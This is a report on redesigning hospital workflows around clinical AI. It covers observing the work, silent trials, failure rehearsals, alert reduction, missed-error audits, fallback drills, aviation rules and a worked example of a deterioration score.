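| Decide which steps to drop, move or keep | New checks pile up on top of old duties | Good in breast screening, weak elsewhere |
| Run the AI silently on live data | Wrong thresholds and missing data reach real cases | Several direct demonstrations |
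| Rehearse with the AI wrong, absent or in another mode | Staff meet their first failure in real work | Long use in aviation, little testing with hospital AI |
| Name who acts and who may switch the AI off | A warning or error has no owner | Accident investigations |
| Set aside time for reviewing | Approval becomes a formality | Indirect |
| Limit and retire alerts | People stop responding | Before-and-after programmes |
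| Train people on the AI's failures | People accept wrong output | Small experiments |
| Track outcomes and missed errors | Heavy use hides harm | Mostly reasoning and cases |
| Keep a practised fallback | Work breaks down when the AI does | Incident reports |

### Studying the work first

Written procedures leave out much of what people do, so someone has to watch the work. DHInsights' *Workflow refinement, not model performance, drives successful AI adoption* (2026) describes how Christus Health, a US hospital group, maps what its staff do before it installs any AI. In 80% to 90% of its working sessions, nobody has a written account of the workflow. Observers should also watch a night or weekend shift and ask staff about workarounds. For example, a hospital that had seen nurses scan patient barcodes from a key ring would know that a completed scan does not prove the right patient got the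 drug.

ONC, the US government's health software office, publishes safety guides for electronic health records. One of them, *Organizational Responsibilities* (2025), recommends drawing a flowchart of each affected process, having doctors, nurses, office staff and technicians review it, and simulating any major change. ONC rates the strength of this recommendation as medium.

Managers can then use the map to decide what to do with each step. If the AI now does the work of a step, they can drop that step. If the work still matters but the AI has made it harder, they can move it to someone better placed to do it. If nobody knows why a step exists, it is safer to keep it until someone finds out.

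When MedStar Health introduced an AI that matches patients to orthopaedic specialists, it cut the 16 questions clinicians had wanted patients to answer before booking to four. According to DHInsights, more patients then went on to book and doctors were satisfied with the matches, but MedStar gave no figures. DHInsights also cites a 2025 McKinsey survey of 1,491 organisations in which workflow redesign, among 25 factors, had the strongest link to financial benefit from generative AI. Only 21% had fundamentally redesigned any workflows. The survey does not prove that redesign caused the benefit, because well-run companies may be better at both redesigning workflows and making money.

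Diagramming a workflow can reveal some possible failures before anyone buys software. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) draw the work in separate lanes for people and the AI, mark every hand-off between them, and ask how each could fail. They then use the diagram to trace the causes and consequences of each failure.

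In one invented example, an AI recommends a new landing order when an aircraft asks to land unexpectedly. The recommendation might change every few seconds, or a busy controller might not have time to understand it. If this keeps happening, some controllers will ignore the AI and others will follow it without understanding it. The method has not yet been shown to prevent accidents, but trying it takes little effort.

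### Running the AI silently

In a silent trial, the AI processes live cases but the people doing the work do not see its output. The organisation can compare that output with what later happened, at almost no risk to anyone. The London screening services learned from a silent trial that their AI's threshold was badly wrong for their current machines.

The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto ran a silent trial of a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have a blockage. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.90 in development and 0.50 in the trial. The trial patients differed from the development patients in age and in which kidney was affected, and the image format had changed. After the team corrected for these differences, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial patients.

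Many hospitals skip local testing. *New guidance on responsible use of AI*, a 2026 article on children's healthcare, cites research finding that 61% of hospitals using AI had checked its accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked it for bias. A silent trial cannot show how staff will respond to the AI's results, because they never see them, so a live test should follow it.

### Rehearsing the failures

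Staff should next try the AI in a simulation where it is sometimes wrong, unavailable or in an unexpected mode. The simulation should include the other alarms and phone calls of a normal shift. Boeing's tests left out the extra warnings that came with an MCAS failure, so the results were misleading about how quickly crews would respond.

Many American hospitals already test their order-entry software by having staff enter made-up prescriptions for made-up patients and count how many of the dangerous ones the software catches. The average hospital's system caught 54% of the dangerous orders in 2009 and 66% in 2018. Most hospitals had not learned from years of daily use how much their systems missed. The test covers fixed-rule software and does not measure how staff react, but hospitals could extend it to cover AI and staff reactions.

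### Giving people duties and time

For each kind of output, a person in one named role should be required to act within a set time, with someone in a second role taking over if the first person is busy. Everyone affected also needs to know when the system is off, and the Zurich controller did not know. ONC recommends written instructions that let anyone in a hospital's technology department switch off an AI at any hour. Clinicians will often notice a fault first, so they also need a phone number that someone answers day and night.

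An organisation should also limit the AI's output to what its reviewers have time to check. ONC recommends that a person approve AI recommendations before they go to patients, but its list of AI practices does not mention giving that person time to review them. ONC's *High Priority Practices* (2025) recommends giving clinicians enough time to manage their electronic inboxes, and hospitals could apply the same principle to reviewing AI output.

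Modi recommends that organisations treat questioning and overriding the AI as normal and put some of the time it saves back into staffing. Reviewers cannot catch errors in work they have no time to read, but no trial has measured how much protected review time reduces errors.

### Cleaning up alerts

Two American hospitals have published results from efforts to reduce alerts, neither of which involved AI. One of them, Boston Medical Center, changed the heart-monitor alarms on one cardiology ward. It removed minor alarms that silenced themselves, widened some heart-rate limits, and kept alarms that a nurse had to answer. Audible alarms fell from about 88,000 a week to about 10,000. The hospital reported no harm from missed alarms, but a short trial on one ward could easily have missed a rare case.

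Vanderbilt University Medical Center asked its clinicians to review alerts in its patient records. The hospital had 419 different alerts, which appeared about 488,000 times a week in total. In two three-month rounds, volunteers examined 84 of the alerts and rewrote, narrowed or removed many. The weekly total fell by about 15%. Only about 43,000 of the original 488,000 had interrupted anyone's work, so this drop does not show how much interruptions fell.

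The Boston result was much larger, probably because a few badly chosen settings caused most of the noise. A hospital should therefore start with the alerts that appear most often. It should also give each alert an owner and a review date, and ask for evidence before adding another.

Showing context with an alert can also make it easier to dismiss safely. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, give the example of a marathon runner whose normal resting heart rate keeps setting off a hospital alarm. If the screen shows the runner's usual rate beside the current one, staff can see that the alarm limit is wrong for this patient. The paper's advice is based on 120 articles and the opinions of designers who tried it, so the paper does not show how the advice affects patients.

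### Training people to expect errors

Telling people that an AI can be wrong seems less useful than letting them experience its mistakes. In a 2008 laboratory experiment by Bahner's group, 24 people ran a simulated process plant with a computer that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen some wrong diagnoses in training checked the computer's later advice more thoroughly. With so few participants, the experiment is weaker evidence about whether they also catch more errors.

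AHRQ recommends that hospitals teach clinicians when to rely on a tool, when to question it and how to step in. The AI's mistakes in the silent trial would make good teaching examples, because they come from the hospital's own cases. Staff will need new examples after each major update.

### Looking for missed errors

Usage figures and override rates don't reveal errors that both the person and the AI missed. To find those errors, someone has to examine cases that the AI passed as normal. If 1% of those cases contain an error, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one error, and a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance.

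Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* recommends checking tools that influence clinical decisions more often than those that help with paperwork. (The Joint Commission accredits US hospitals, and CHAI, the Coalition for Health AI, is a group of health organisations and technology companies.) The document also advises hospitals to agree with suppliers on how suppliers will notify them of updates, since an update may require an unplanned check. Modi adds that managers should measure alert burden and fatigue as well as accuracy.

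Reports from staff can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. AHRQ suggests adding AI categories to hospitals' incident forms, because existing forms may not capture plausible but wrong answers. In August 2026 the patient-safety organisation ECRI opened its reporting network to AI errors (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Pooled reports can reveal a fault that each hospital has seen only once, though the number of reports will depend heavily on how willing people are to file them.

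### Keeping a fallback that works

A written backup procedure does little good if nobody has practised it. An analysis of 76 American safety reports about failures of electronic records found that in 46% of them, staff had no backup procedure or did not follow it. Incident reports over-represent cases where something went wrong, so this percentage would not apply to all failures.

ONC recommends at least one unannounced drill a year in which staff work without the electronic record. It also recommends a procedure for work that now depends on AI. An AI failure needs its own drill, because the AI can stop while the rest of the record keeps working, and staff may not notice. Drills also maintain the skills that Bainbridge expected operators to lose.

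### What aviation requires and hospitals recommend

Several of these practices are compulsory in aviation. A 2013 US rule requires the equipment that crews use in new airliner designs to behave in ways they can predict and to let them intervene when necessary. As far as practicable, the equipment must also help them manage the mistakes that can reasonably be expected from a crew acting in good faith. Manufacturers usually show that they comply partly through simulator tests with pilots.

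Other rules require an autopilot to display its current mode and any mode change, and the position of a switch does not count as a display. Designers must also rank alerts by priority and minimize false and unnecessary ones. These rules apply mainly to new designs, so an updated older aircraft may not have to meet some of them, as was the case with the 737 MAX's crew alerts.

Airline pilots also have to show regularly that they can cope when automation fails. The standard US rules require captains to have a proficiency check or simulator training every six months, and other pilots every year, though airlines can get approval for different schedules. Since 2019, simulator training has had to include stalls, unreliable airspeed and flying by hand, so it covers the rare moments when the automation shuts off or gives the crew misleading information.

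Hospitals have plenty of advice on the same subjects but few equivalent duties. US device rules exempt decision-support software that clinicians can check themselves. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains that this exemption does not cover software for urgent decisions, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the software's reasoning. One of the guidance's examples is software that uses hourly heart-rate and oxygen readings to warn of deterioration. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, describes the January revision of that guidance as incremental.

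The FDA is still developing its rules for generative AI. AHA News' *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices* (2026) reports that the American Hospital Association sent the agency its views on possible regulatory frameworks in October. Even complete product rules would not determine how many nurses a hospital needs to answer the alerts.

The ONC guides address that question more directly. Since 2022, Medicare has required hospitals to attest each year that they have assessed themselves against the guides, but the guides are informational, and following them does not establish compliance with any law. ONC suggests that small organisations considering AI wait for better evidence.

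The Joint Commission's certification for responsible AI use, launched in June 2026, is also voluntary. It assesses the organisation and does not approve individual tools (Fierce Healthcare, *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*). Hackensack Meridian Health became the first to earn it in August (Hughes, 2026, *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification*). In December the American College of Radiology announced an accreditation programme for departments that use AI. It will start with ten pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, 2026, *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*). It is too early to know whether either programme makes patients safer.

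Copying aviation's rules exactly would not work in hospitals. Pilots of one aircraft type use much the same cockpit everywhere, so one set of tests can serve thousands of flights a day. Patients, records and staffing differ at each hospital site, so testing an AI locally matters more. Hospitals could more easily copy pilots' regular practice at handling failures, because an annual session with a failing AI would need no new technology.

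### A deterioration score, introduced in two ways

Suppose a 500-bed hospital buys an AI that scores each ward patient's risk of serious decline. Its existing rapid response team works 55 hours a week, on weekdays. All the numbers in this example are invented.

In a retrofit, the hospital switches the score on everywhere and sends each alert to the bedside nurse and the ward doctor. The score produces 40 alerts a day about 25 patients, because some are repeats. If each recipient spends five minutes on each alert, staff lose 6.7 hours a day that nobody planned for. The nurse and the doctor may each assume that the other will act. When the data feed fails one night, the screen goes blank and staff think nobody is at risk.

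For the redesign, the hospital first observes its wards on several shifts, then runs the score silently for eight weeks. On an average day five patients deteriorate, and the score flags four of them. Eight weeks would include about 280 such patients, enough to estimate the 80% detection rate to within about five percentage points. A two-week trial would estimate it to within about nine points.

The silent trial also shows that five of the 25 patients flagged each day are already under specialist review or receiving comfort care. The hospital removes alerts for these five and all repeat alerts, which leaves 20 alerts a day. Three of these are for patients who will deteriorate.

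| | Retrofit | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Who responds | Bedside nurse and ward doctor | Rapid response nurse |
| Alerts a day | 40 | 20 |
| Time spent on each | 5 minutes by each of two people | 15 minutes by one person |
| Staff time a day | 6.7 hours, unplanned | 5 hours, planned |
| When the score fails | A blank screen | A "no score" message and a return to the usual checks |
| Who can switch it off | Unclear | Technology staff on duty, at the nurse's request |

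The redesign takes less time but costs more. To answer alerts around the clock, the team needs at least three more full-time nurses to cover another 113 hours a week. If the hospital cannot afford them, it can send alerts only during the team's existing hours and keep its usual checks at night. Alerts will then cover only a third of the week, but somebody will answer each one.

Before the launch, nurses rehearse three situations. In the first, the score stays low while the patient is clearly getting worse. In the second, the data feed stops. In the third, an update has made the score show the last known value when new readings are missing, so a patient can look stable only because nobody has taken new readings. The hospital keeps the old rule that any nurse can call the team without an alert.

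Two wards start first, and the others join in random order over the following months so that the team can fairly compare wards with and without the score. Each week the team reviews every patient on the participating wards who deteriorated without an alert. Once the score covers the whole hospital, the team will review about 14 such patients a week, including seven whom the score missed and seven whose alerts the hospital had removed. The team also checks how quickly a nurse reached each flagged patient, and pauses the expansion if too many waited over half an hour.

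Deaths and cardiac arrests matter most, but they will take longest to interpret. If ward cardiac arrests fell from 60 in one year to 45 in the next, the difference could easily be due to chance. Even with data from 11 hospitals, it was hard to tell how much of the fall in deaths at RWJBarnabas came from its programme.

### The case for small steps

Managers may object that redesign is slow and expensive and could make things worse, and they are partly right. The Pittsburgh hospital may have delayed urgent drugs when it changed its emergency care to suit new software. Several of the redesigned screening workflows in Aberdeen would have increased recalls. Staff also have years of experience with an old workflow, while a new one may have undiscovered faults.

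This is a better argument against changing everything at once than against redesign in general. Watching the work takes days or weeks, and a silent trial leaves the existing workflow running. Modi suggests testing targeted changes over three to six months without major technology spending. An organisation could first remove a second check from a tenth of its low-risk cases, chosen at random. A mistake in the new workflow would affect few people, and the remaining low-risk cases would provide a comparison.

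Small steps have drawbacks too. While the old and new workflows run side by side, staff may do some of the work twice, and a temporary check can become permanent because nobody wants to be the one to remove it. It helps to set an end date and decide beforehand what result would justify each choice. Some changes also cannot stay half-finished for long. If half of a hospital's wards order drugs in one system and half in another, each patient transfer between the two systems adds a chance of error.

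An organisation can reverse a step in introducing AI only while it still has the people and skills to work the old way. If it has let its reviewers go, it may need months to replace them, even though it can switch off the AI in a minute. Staff cuts should therefore come last, after the new workflow has withstood at least one outage and one major software update.
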